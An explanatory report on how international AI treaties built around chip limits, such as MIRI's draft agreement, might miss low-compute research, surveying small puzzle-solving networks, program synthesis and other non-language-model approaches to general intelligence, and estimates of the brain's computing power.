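# Monitoring and verifying low-compute AI research under international treaties

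## What would AI treaties limit, and why might limits on computing power not be enough?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed international treaties that would slow or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most aim to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some would halt development earlier, before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as good as humans across cognitive tasks.

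Most proposed AI treaties would limit computing power. Developers train today's leading systems on thousands of specialised chips, and governments can find and count chips in such numbers. Verification, the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the rules, would therefore rely largely on tracking hardware. But some AI research is low-compute, meaning that its decisive experiments fit on equipment too small for the proposed treaties to monitor, roughly sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips or fewer. If such research led to AGI, monitoring based on counting chips could miss it entirely.

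No treaty of this kind is in force, and in December 2026 none looks close. The United States has a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a critical commentary, notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A few days before the signing, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to both governments' statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither the accord nor the US-China agreement limits training or chips. Trump and China's President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed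 that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants more and hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His four proposed guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and misuse, but do not include a cap on computing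 power. The Greek outlet enikos.gr, relaying Politico in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, says Burnham will probably avoid any substantive step at the G20 summit in Miami this December.

### Why the proposals count chips

AI progress depends on chips, algorithms and data. Chips supply the computation, algorithms are the methods by which a system learns, and data are the text, images and other records it learns from. An inspector would have little to look for with algorithms or data, because a researcher can describe an algorithm in a paper or keep it in her head, and anyone who has a dataset can easily copy it. Chips would be easier to inspect because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

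The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that argues for halting work on superintelligence, based a draft treaty on this difference in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip supply chain that depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in them, and most AI chips are made with a process that probably only two or three plants support. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The paper notes, however, that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

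Chips are also easier to regulate because they are expensive and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $30,000 each. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably locate one with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000. Below 100, they write, finding the chips "may start to become quite difficult". These are the drafters' judgements, and they cite no trials of finding hidden clusters of different sizes. Still, it is hard to dispute that chips are easy to regulate only when a project needs a lot of them.

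### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and could each veto decisions. Other states would join later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and keep the technical definitions up to date. Most of the provisions in the fifteen articles support two numerical limits, one on the size of training runs and one on how much hardware anyone may hold without supervision.

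The agreement first limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must report the code, the data and the expected size in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Such a run may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Developers have already released the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of many such models, and nobody can recall them.

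The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a sister treaty whose Article IV contains the same three figures. One difference is that the sister treaty treats thirty days of silence from the international authority as approval, unless the authority has asked for more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, work at MIRI, so the match between the two texts doesn't independently support the figures.

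Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed that threshold by then. The researchers expect systems below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted some margin for better ones. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they offer the thresholds as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

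They would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but they chose computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since called for shared standards with thresholds on capability instead. It names perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the most promising measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity suits language models, but a system that did not work by predicting text might have no meaningful score. OpenAI says the standards should accommodate different technical approaches, but a capability test also requires the developer's cooperation, which a secret project would not give.

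The hardware limit is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Any set of chips with more than sixteen H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on a task. A cap on the set's total memory is meant to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over several small sets.

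Governments would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. From then on, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to its declared site. They would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of operators' reported work to check how the chips are used. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the remaining articles restrict some kinds of research, protect whistleblowers, provide for short-notice inspections, and allow responses to violations that range from sanctions to, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military action.

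The sixteen-chip limit reflects what inspectors could hope to find at least as much as what would be dangerous. The drafters thought that training on this scale probably poses little risk. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would not affect hobbyists; MIRI compares a cluster of this size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. But the drafters also chose sixteen partly because lower limits would be increasingly impossible to enforce, and they expect enforcing even this one to be a challenge. They acknowledge that the Technical Body might later have to lower the limit to eight.

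### What sixteen chips can do

The two limits fit together because sixteen chips are slow. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Real training never reaches the peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and 40 per cent is a reasonable working assumption. The sum then goes as follows:

```
speed:       16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second
10^22 FLOP:  10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 million seconds, about 18 days
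10^24 FLOP:  10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) = 156 million seconds, about 5 years
```

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times because they assume that chips run at 50 per cent of their peak speed and use a less precise number format (8 bits per number instead of 16), which roughly doubles their speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

| Training compute | What the draft agreement attaches to it | Sixteen H100s, 40% of 16-bit peak | Sixteen H100s, 50% of 8-bit peak |
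|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling on further training of older models | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

On either set of assumptions, a group with sixteen unmonitored chips would need only weeks to enter the band that requires approval. The drafters accept this and rely on the upper ceiling, which the same group would need years to reach. They call such an attempt "somewhat impractical". The margin is thinner for models that predate the agreement, which somebody could train past the 10^23 ceiling in ten weeks to six months.

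A limit on chips protects by delaying dangerous capabilities. The calculation shows how long it takes to perform a given number of operations, but this is the time needed to reach a dangerous capability only if that capability keeps requiring about as many operations as it does today. Sixteen chips running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations whatever the method, but better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

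### Three ways past a limit on chips

A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, such as training large neural networks on text. Scher and colleagues write that other paradigms would probably need far less computation than the present one, and that "the agreement would not be robust to their success". They give no estimate there of how much less, and no argument for "probably". When they discuss objections to their proposed agreement, they grant that it may rely too heavily on AI staying in its current paradigm. They reply that the agreement would likely suffice if governments adopted it soon, and that delay could make things worse.

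The agreement's first article forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", so a small team using a new method would be breaking the rules like anyone else. The weakness is in verification, because nothing in the chip registers, camera footage or inspections would lead anyone to investigate that team.

How much this matters depends on which of three kinds of progress the team has made. Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them.

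The most familiar kind of progress is better methods for today's models, which let developers train large neural networks to the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. If that continued under the treaty, a result that takes sixteen chips five years now would take them about 200 days with the methods of two years later, and a little over two months with the methods of three years later. Progress also comes in jumps. The same researchers cite a 7.2-fold saving from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty can respond to steady progress, because the Technical Body would see improvement in the medium-sized runs it monitors and could lower the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately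 for thirty days. This works until the thresholds reach hardware too common to monitor. A large jump that its inventors kept secret would be harder to handle, because nobody else would know that the thresholds needed to be lowered.

Limits on hardware would still work against a new paradigm that needs scaling up, though later than one would like. Suppose that a team finds a new way to build AI that shows promise on a handful of chips but reaches human-level performance only on thousands. Counting chips would miss the discovery but catch the scaling up, at least if it used AI chips, because the team would have to assemble a large cluster or apply to use a declared one, where inspectors would notice a technique missing from the approved list. The limits might fail in two cases. First, the new method might run best on ordinary processors, which member states can sell to each other freely under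 the agreement, although its definition of AI chips includes other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Second, scaling up could take 200 chips instead of 10,000, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a project of that size. Even when inspectors would catch the large cluster, a state that had finished the small experiments in secret would know exactly what to build if it left the agreement. That shortens its breakout time, the time between deciding to break an agreement and reaching the prohibited capability.

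If a new paradigm never needed scaling up, no stage of the work would cross a threshold. Both the discovery and the finished system would fit on sixteen chips, one chip, or a desktop computer. Lowering the thresholds would not solve this. MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines, so a limit strict enough to catch a project on one or two chips would soon restrict home computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. To catch such projects, governments would have to monitor people and ideas instead of computing power.

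The drafters' remark about other paradigms covers both of these last possibilities without distinguishing them, but the difference matters greatly for a treaty. Controls on chips would remain useful against new paradigms that need scaling up, with warning time the main loss, but would do almost nothing against paradigms that don't. Which kind is more likely depends partly on what researchers working on approaches other than language models are building, and on how much computation they expect it to need.

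## Which approaches outside language models aim at general intelligence with little computing power?

Several groups hope to reach general intelligence without large language models. Some train networks thousands of times smaller than those models, and some search for short computer programs. Others imitate parts of the brain, reason with explicit symbols, or build agents that learn by acting. Most of these projects could probably run their current experiments on sixteen H100s or fewer, though a young method often uses little computing power only because nobody has had a reason to scale it up yet.

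The evidence is best for the small networks, because their designers work on the same puzzles as the makers of language models.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first of these puzzles in 2019. He defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills and solves problems that nobody built or trained it for, so he wanted a test that nobody could prepare for. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. All the pairs in a puzzle follow the same hidden rule, such as "move each object one cell to the right". The solver then gets a new input grid and two attempts to produce the matching output. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond what small children have of objects, counting and shapes.

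People find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the hidden puzzles of the original set, ARC-AGI-1. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025.

Anyone can download the public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and a yearly contest, keeps other puzzles hidden to check that a system has not simply been fitted to the public ones. Scores on the hidden puzzles are more reliable and usually lower.

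### Very small networks that revise their answers

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to wide attention. Most of the team works at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Their network, HRM, has 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, about 25,000 times as many.

HRM takes in a whole puzzle grid and produces a whole answer grid without writing out its reasoning in words. It has two modules, which Wang and colleagues modelled loosely on fast and slow processes in the brain. In each cycle, the low-level module updates its internal state twice while the high-level module's state stays fixed. The high-level module then updates once, and the low-level module starts again using that new state. HRM produces an answer after two cycles. An outer loop repeats this process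 up to sixteen times, feeding the internal state back in each time. During training, the software compares every attempt with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters, so HRM learns to improve on an imperfect attempt.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM on only about 1,000 examples for each kind of task, with no text and no pretraining. For ARC-AGI they made more examples by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. HRM solved 40.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI language model of the time. An ordinary network of the same size, trained in the same way but without the loops, solved 21 per cent.

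"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" claims that its model, HRM, solves Sudoku puzzles almost perfectly after training on 1,000 examples, but that result came from a version of the dataset with 3.8 million examples. With 1,000, HRM solved 55 per cent of the puzzles.

ARC Prize ran the published code for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on hidden puzzles and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress. It then changed one part of the method at a time to find out where the performance came from.

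The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little to the model's score. When the testers replaced it with an untuned, ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original. The outer loop had a much larger effect. A single revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with many revisions scored over 15 points higher even when it could answer only once.

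The most revealing test changed the training data. HRM had trained on 960 puzzles, including the example pairs (but not the answers) of the 400 puzzles used to evaluate it. When the testers removed the other 560, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. So HRM had learned fairly little from one puzzle that helped with another, and most of its performance came from fitting the examples of the puzzles it had to solve. Its design also requires this fitting, because when HRM answers, it receives only the input grid and a label identifying the puzzle, without the example pairs. It cannot use a label it has never trained on, so it must be retrained before it can attempt a new puzzle.

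Later work supports the conclusion about the loop. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five designs on grid puzzles over sixteen steps. HRM and two other looping networks steadily corrected their errors, while the two designs without a loop did not improve.

#### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, kept the loop and dropped most of the rest. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presents the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one two-layer network and 7 million parameters. It keeps three things in memory: the question x, the current answer y, and a set of working notes z that never leave the network. In outline, it works like this:

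```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:   z = network(x, y, z)    revise the notes
        y = network(y, z)                         revise the answer
    in training: compare y with the correct answer, adjust the network
```

On the public evaluation sets, TRM solved 44.6 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. A copy of ARC Prize's replication notes, *trm arc prize verification*, gives 40 and 6.2 per cent.

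The ARC-AGI training took around three days on four H100s. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, it used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, one twenty-fourth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval. A group with sixteen unmonitored H100s could repeat the run nearly 500 times a year. That would allow a lot of trial and error, which is how most new methods are found.

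TRM's accuracy on difficult Sudokus fell from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent when its network was enlarged from two layers to four, with the number of loops adjusted to keep the amount of computation about equal. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network memorises such a small dataset instead of learning from it, but she says she has no theory to support this. The result might reverse with more data. So far, no one has shown that TRM develops into a general system when given more chips.

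#### CompressARC

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, went further and trained their network only on the puzzle it was solving. The network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, which start at random values for each puzzle.

The idea comes from data compression. Suppose someone had to write the shortest possible program that prints an entire puzzle, and could fill in the missing grid however they liked. A program that listed every cell would be long. A program that used the puzzle's rule would be much shorter, and the same rule would probably fill the missing grid correctly. Trying every program would take far too long, so Liao and Gu search only among programs of one form, in which a small network turns random numbers into grids. They then adjust the network and the distribution of its input, in small steps, to reduce this quantity:

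```
L = KL( N(μ,Σ) ‖ N(0,I) )  +  cross-entropy(network output, known grids)
```

The first term measures how much information it takes to specify the network's input. The second measures how much more it takes to correct the output where it differs from the known grids. Together they approximate the length of the program, apart from a constant.

CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070 gaming graphics card. At that rate, one card would process all 400 puzzles in about five and a half days. A standard image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75 per cent.

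The restriction on CompressARC's data is real, but Liao and Gu built in some of the knowledge that other systems learn from data. They acknowledge that they engineered the network's layers heavily. It treats rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and it has built-in operations for shifting a pattern by one cell or extending it along a line. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to decide what to build in.

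#### Newer results

Researchers continued to shrink and speed up these models in 2026. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2-million-parameter relative of HRM and TRM. McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) had already addressed part of the retraining problem. McGovern trained a TRM on 1,280 public puzzles for two days on four H100s, then adapted it to unseen puzzles within the ARC Prize contest's time limits. The adapted model solved 6.67 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

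The largest improvement came from Cognizant, an IT services company. Its *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a transformer with 75 million parameters solved about 76 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one H100. A faster version reached about 44 per cent in roughly 17 minutes.

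That is about the score TRM reached in October 2025 after twelve chip-days. If Cognizant's figures are right, the computing time needed for this score fell about a thousandfold in under a year, whereas Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of threefold a year for language models. The two rates are not really comparable, because Cognizant's engineers designed the model around one kind of puzzle, and large savings are much easier to find on a narrow task. The figures are also the company's own, on public puzzles. Still, a treaty body that assumed a threefold annual gain everywhere would have greatly underestimated the gain here.

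### Program synthesis

Chollet favours program synthesis. A synthesiser looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. Anyone can check a candidate program by running it on the examples, but finding one is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Ndea, a company that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2025, aims to train neural networks that guide the search towards promising programs. It had a research plan but no benchmark result when it launched.

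Most of the published successes get their guidance from a language model instead. Chollet and colleagues describe a two-phase cycle in which the system generates many candidate programs, then tests them on the example pairs and uses the failures to write better ones. Eric Pang's version writes Python and builds up a library of useful pieces, while Jeremy Berman's evolves instructions in plain English. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists September 2025 scores on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles of 26 per cent for Pang, at a total running cost of $476, and 29.4 per cent for Berman, at $3,648.

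These systems use little computing power only if one excludes what was used to train the language model inside them. Excluding it may be right for a treaty, because a small team could keep using an already released model as a component, and inspectors could not stop a large training run that had already happened.

Liao and Gu list a brute-force search program that uses no neural network and scored 40 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without training, about the same as TRM. Nobody considers that program a step towards general intelligence, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the small networks as one.

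### Small models beside language models in 2026

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% (public) | 4% |
| HRM | 27 million | 32% (hidden) | 2% (hidden) |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% (public) | 7.8% (public) |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | about 76% (public) | about 17% |
| OpenAI o3, high setting, 2024 | undisclosed | 87.5% (hidden) | – |
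| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | undisclosed | – | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro inside Noemon's solver, April 2026 | undisclosed | – | 92.5% (public, self-reported) |

In Jolicoeur-Martineau's 2025 comparison, TRM beat several well-known language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is now a poor guide to the best language models, because Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 a few months later, and 54 per cent with additional software from the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers.

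The small models are no cheaper to use than large language models. HRM cost $1.68 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, because ARC Prize had to train it as part of the test, whereas Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81. But HRM did not need the enormous training run that the language model needed beforehand, and that difference matters for a treaty that limits training.

ARC Prize has since moved to a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. The score for each level is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped at one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A system that needs ten times as many moves as a person therefore gets 1 per cent. Every language model tested at the launch scored below 1 per cent. By September,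 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In late November 2026, the community leaderboard listed no model related to HRM or TRM under ARC-AGI-3. That summer, ARC Prize had awarded the first milestone prizes in its open-source contest to three teams, all of which used language models with about 30 billion parameters, roughly 4,000 times as many as TRM. The teams had strong reasons to try small methods that need little computing power, and they chose small language models. This is only weak evidence against tiny networks, since a contest with a deadline favours familiar tools.

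### Puzzle scores as evidence of generality

Liao and Gu present CompressARC as a challenge to the assumption that intelligence must come from massive pretraining. They seem partly right, since a network running on a gaming card can learn an unfamiliar rule from two or three examples, without training on internet text. Many researchers would have doubted that before 2025.

But these models are still far from being general systems. One version of TRM solved 87.4 per cent of the difficult Sudokus but none of the mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau had to use a different type of layer for the mazes, and that version solved 85.3 per cent of them. If a person has to redesign the network to get from one grid puzzle to another, much of the generality comes from the person rather than the network. Training also requires thousands of cases with known correct answers, which are available for few real problems.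 HRM and TRM can also give only one fixed answer to each question, so they cannot yet write, converse or propose alternatives.

The same caution applies to language models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using software that people had written for one ARC-AGI-3 game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. High scores on a known type of problem can come from the designers' understanding of it, whatever the model's size.

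Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the main purpose of ARC-AGI is to expose obstacles to AGI, not to certify that someone has reached it. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Failing to learn a simple rule from three examples shows that a system is not general, but a system that succeeds may be unable to do anything else.

Small networks could matter much more if somebody found a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. The reasoning part might then be small, and the system could look up facts as a person does. Chollet and colleagues argue that today's language models reason well only where their training data already covers the subject, and that progress towards AGI needs new ideas such as this separation. HRM and TRM show that a small network can carry out many steps of computation, but nobody has shown one that reasons about what it looks up. Chollet and colleagues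 have more reason than most to be hopeful about such work, yet they wrote in January 2026 that machines capable of adapting efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

### Active inference and cortex-inspired learning

The remaining programmes use other tests, which makes it harder to compare them with language models or with each other.

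The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference, a theory of the brain in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions that should both bring about outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. The company Verses applied the theory to simple video games in *AXIOM: Learning to Play Games in Minutes with Expanding Object-Centric Models* (Heins and colleagues, 2025). AXIOM divides each image into objects, assigns each object a type, and learns how objects of each type move and interact. It adds a component to its model when the model cannot explain an event, and periodically merges redundant components. Because it learns from single events, it doesn't need the millions of small corrections that training a neural network takes.

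AXIOM learned a range of games within 10,000 steps of play, with far fewer parameters than the neural networks that Heins and colleagues compared it with. Verses has published the code. However, the games suit the method because they contain a few distinct objects that mostly move in straight lines, and AXIOM is built on the assumption that the world is like that. Heins and colleagues have not yet shown that it works in scenes where it is unclear what the objects are.

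The Thousand Brains Project bases its design on the cerebral cortex. It began at Numenta, the company of inventor and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins. Hawkins believes that the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns, each of which learns complete models of objects. The project's software, Monty, works on the same principle. A learning module receives input from a small moving sensor, like a fingertip, and records what the sensor detects at each location on an object. To recognise an object, the module moves the sensor and rules out every stored model that doesn't fit. Several modules can vote on what the object is, which makes recognition faster.

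In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It had to identify each object and its orientation, and it could learn new objects without forgetting the old ones, which is difficult for neural networks. They report that it learned with far less computation than comparable neural networks. All the code is open. Recognising household objects is far from human-level thought, and the project's argument that its approach can get there depends mainly on Hawkins's theory that the cortex uses the same mechanism for abstract ideas as for physical objects.

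### Symbolic hybrids

OpenCog Hyperon, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, combines logical inference, evolutionary program search and neural networks, which other groups pursue separately. All three work on a large graph called the Atomspace, which holds facts, rules and programs in a common format. A programming language called MeTTa lets programs in the graph inspect and rewrite other entries, including other programs. Goertzel hopes that when one method gets stuck, another can supply what it lacks.

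Goertzel and colleagues describe the design in *OpenCog Hyperon: A Framework for AGI at the Human Level and Beyond* (2023), and the code is open. The project has no prominent result, such as a score on a test that outsiders also use. It is also unclear how much hardware the complete system would need. Logic and graph search run well on ordinary processors, which would not be tracked under MIRI's draft, but Hyperon's designers intend the Atomspace to spread across many machines.

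### Reinforcement learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a detour because they learn from what people have written. He wants agents that learn from the results of their own actions throughout their lives. In a 2025 talk, *The OaK Architecture*, he described how such an agent might develop. It would identify features of its experience, such as a bright light or a door opening, and pick the most useful ones. It would set itself the task of bringing each one about, learn a behaviour that does so, and learn to predict the behaviour's results. It would then build plans from these behaviours, and the plans would reveal new features to pick from.

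OaK is a proposal, and Sutton says two essential parts do not exist yet: a way for neural networks to learn continually without losing either old skills or the ability to gain new ones, and a reliable method for generating good new features.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, works on similar problems at Keen Technologies, where Sutton joined him in 2023. Carmack's small team built a machine that plays a real Atari console, using a camera to watch the game and physically moving the joystick. In a 2025 talk, he said algorithms that do well in simulation struggle with such a machine because the game keeps running while they compute, and because the camera and joystick add delays. He also stressed that current methods are bad at learning one game after another. The experiments need little hardware. Keen has presented some of them publicly, but as a private company it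 has no duty to publish a breakthrough.

If OaK worked, it would probably grow to use much more computing power. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that the methods that win in the long run are those that make the best use of growing computing power, and he designed OaK with that in mind. OaK would therefore be one of the paradigms that limits on chips could still slow down.

### World models

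Yann LeCun's work is also an alternative to language models that needs substantial computing power. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta before leaving to found his own company, AMI Labs, thinks a machine needs an internal model of how the world behaves. His method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A network receives part of a video and predicts an abstract summary of the rest, produced by another network, rather than each pixel. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of individual leaves. To plan, the system predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and picks the one that ends closest to its goal.

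In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained such a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. The network could then direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The second stage needed so little data only because the first had used so much. Repeating the first stage from scratch would take far more hardware than training the small puzzle networks.

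| Method | Pursued by | Computing power | Best result | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Sapient Intelligence | Training and testing on 100 puzzles took 9 hours and cost $149 | 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Paper and code public |
| TRM | Jolicoeur-Martineau, Samsung | 4 H100s for about 3 days | 44.6% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Paper and code public |
| CompressARC | Liao and Gu | One gaming card, 20 minutes per puzzle | 20% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Paper and code public |
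| Small transformer | Cognizant | One H100 for about 4 hours | About 76% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Company's own account |
| Program search with a language model | Berman, Pang and others | $476 to $3,648 per test, plus the language model's training | 29.4% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Papers and code public |
| Program search with purpose-built networks | Ndea | Undisclosed | None at its launch in 2025 | Private company |
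| Active inference (AXIOM) | Verses | Small | Learned simple games in 10,000 steps | Paper and code public |
| Cortex-inspired learning (Monty) | Thousand Brains Project | Small | Recognised 77 simulated objects and their orientation | Paper and code public |
| Symbolic hybrid (Hyperon) | Goertzel and colleagues | Unclear for the full system | No comparable score | Paper and code public |
| Learning from experience (OaK) | Sutton | Untested, designed to grow | A design with missing parts | Public talk |
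| Learning from experience (Atari robot) | Keen Technologies | Small | Played a physical Atari console | Public talk, private company |
| World model (V-JEPA 2) | Meta | Large | Directed robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories | Paper, code and weights public |

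## How little computing power could general intelligence need?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn a language, do physics or run a company, so general intelligence does not physically require a data centre. But neurons and chips work so differently that the brain's power use is a poor guide to how many chips would do the same job. It is more useful to estimate how many arithmetic operations a computer would need each second to match a brain, and how many it would need in total to learn what a person learns.

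### Estimating the brain's computation

Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) summarises his investigation for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

The method he trusts most adds up the work of modelling the signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, which communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. On the figures Carlsmith finds most plausible, the sum goes like this:

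```
synapses in the brain:             10^14 to 10^15
spikes per neuron:                 0.1 to 1 per second
spikes arriving at synapses:       10^13 to 10^15 per second
operations to model each arrival:  1 to 100 FLOP
total:                             10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second
```

The low end assumes that one operation captures what a spike does to the next neuron, while the high end allows a hundred in case the effect is more complicated. Modelling what makes each neuron fire gives the same range, and several models of learning fall within it. The brain also has slower and less precise chemical signals, but Carlsmith doubts they would add much to the total.

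Another method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, estimates the computing power that job needs, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs about 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use at least 10,000 times as many operations as Moravec estimated. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain means multiplying by between a thousand and a million, depending on whether one compares weight, cells, synapses or energy use.

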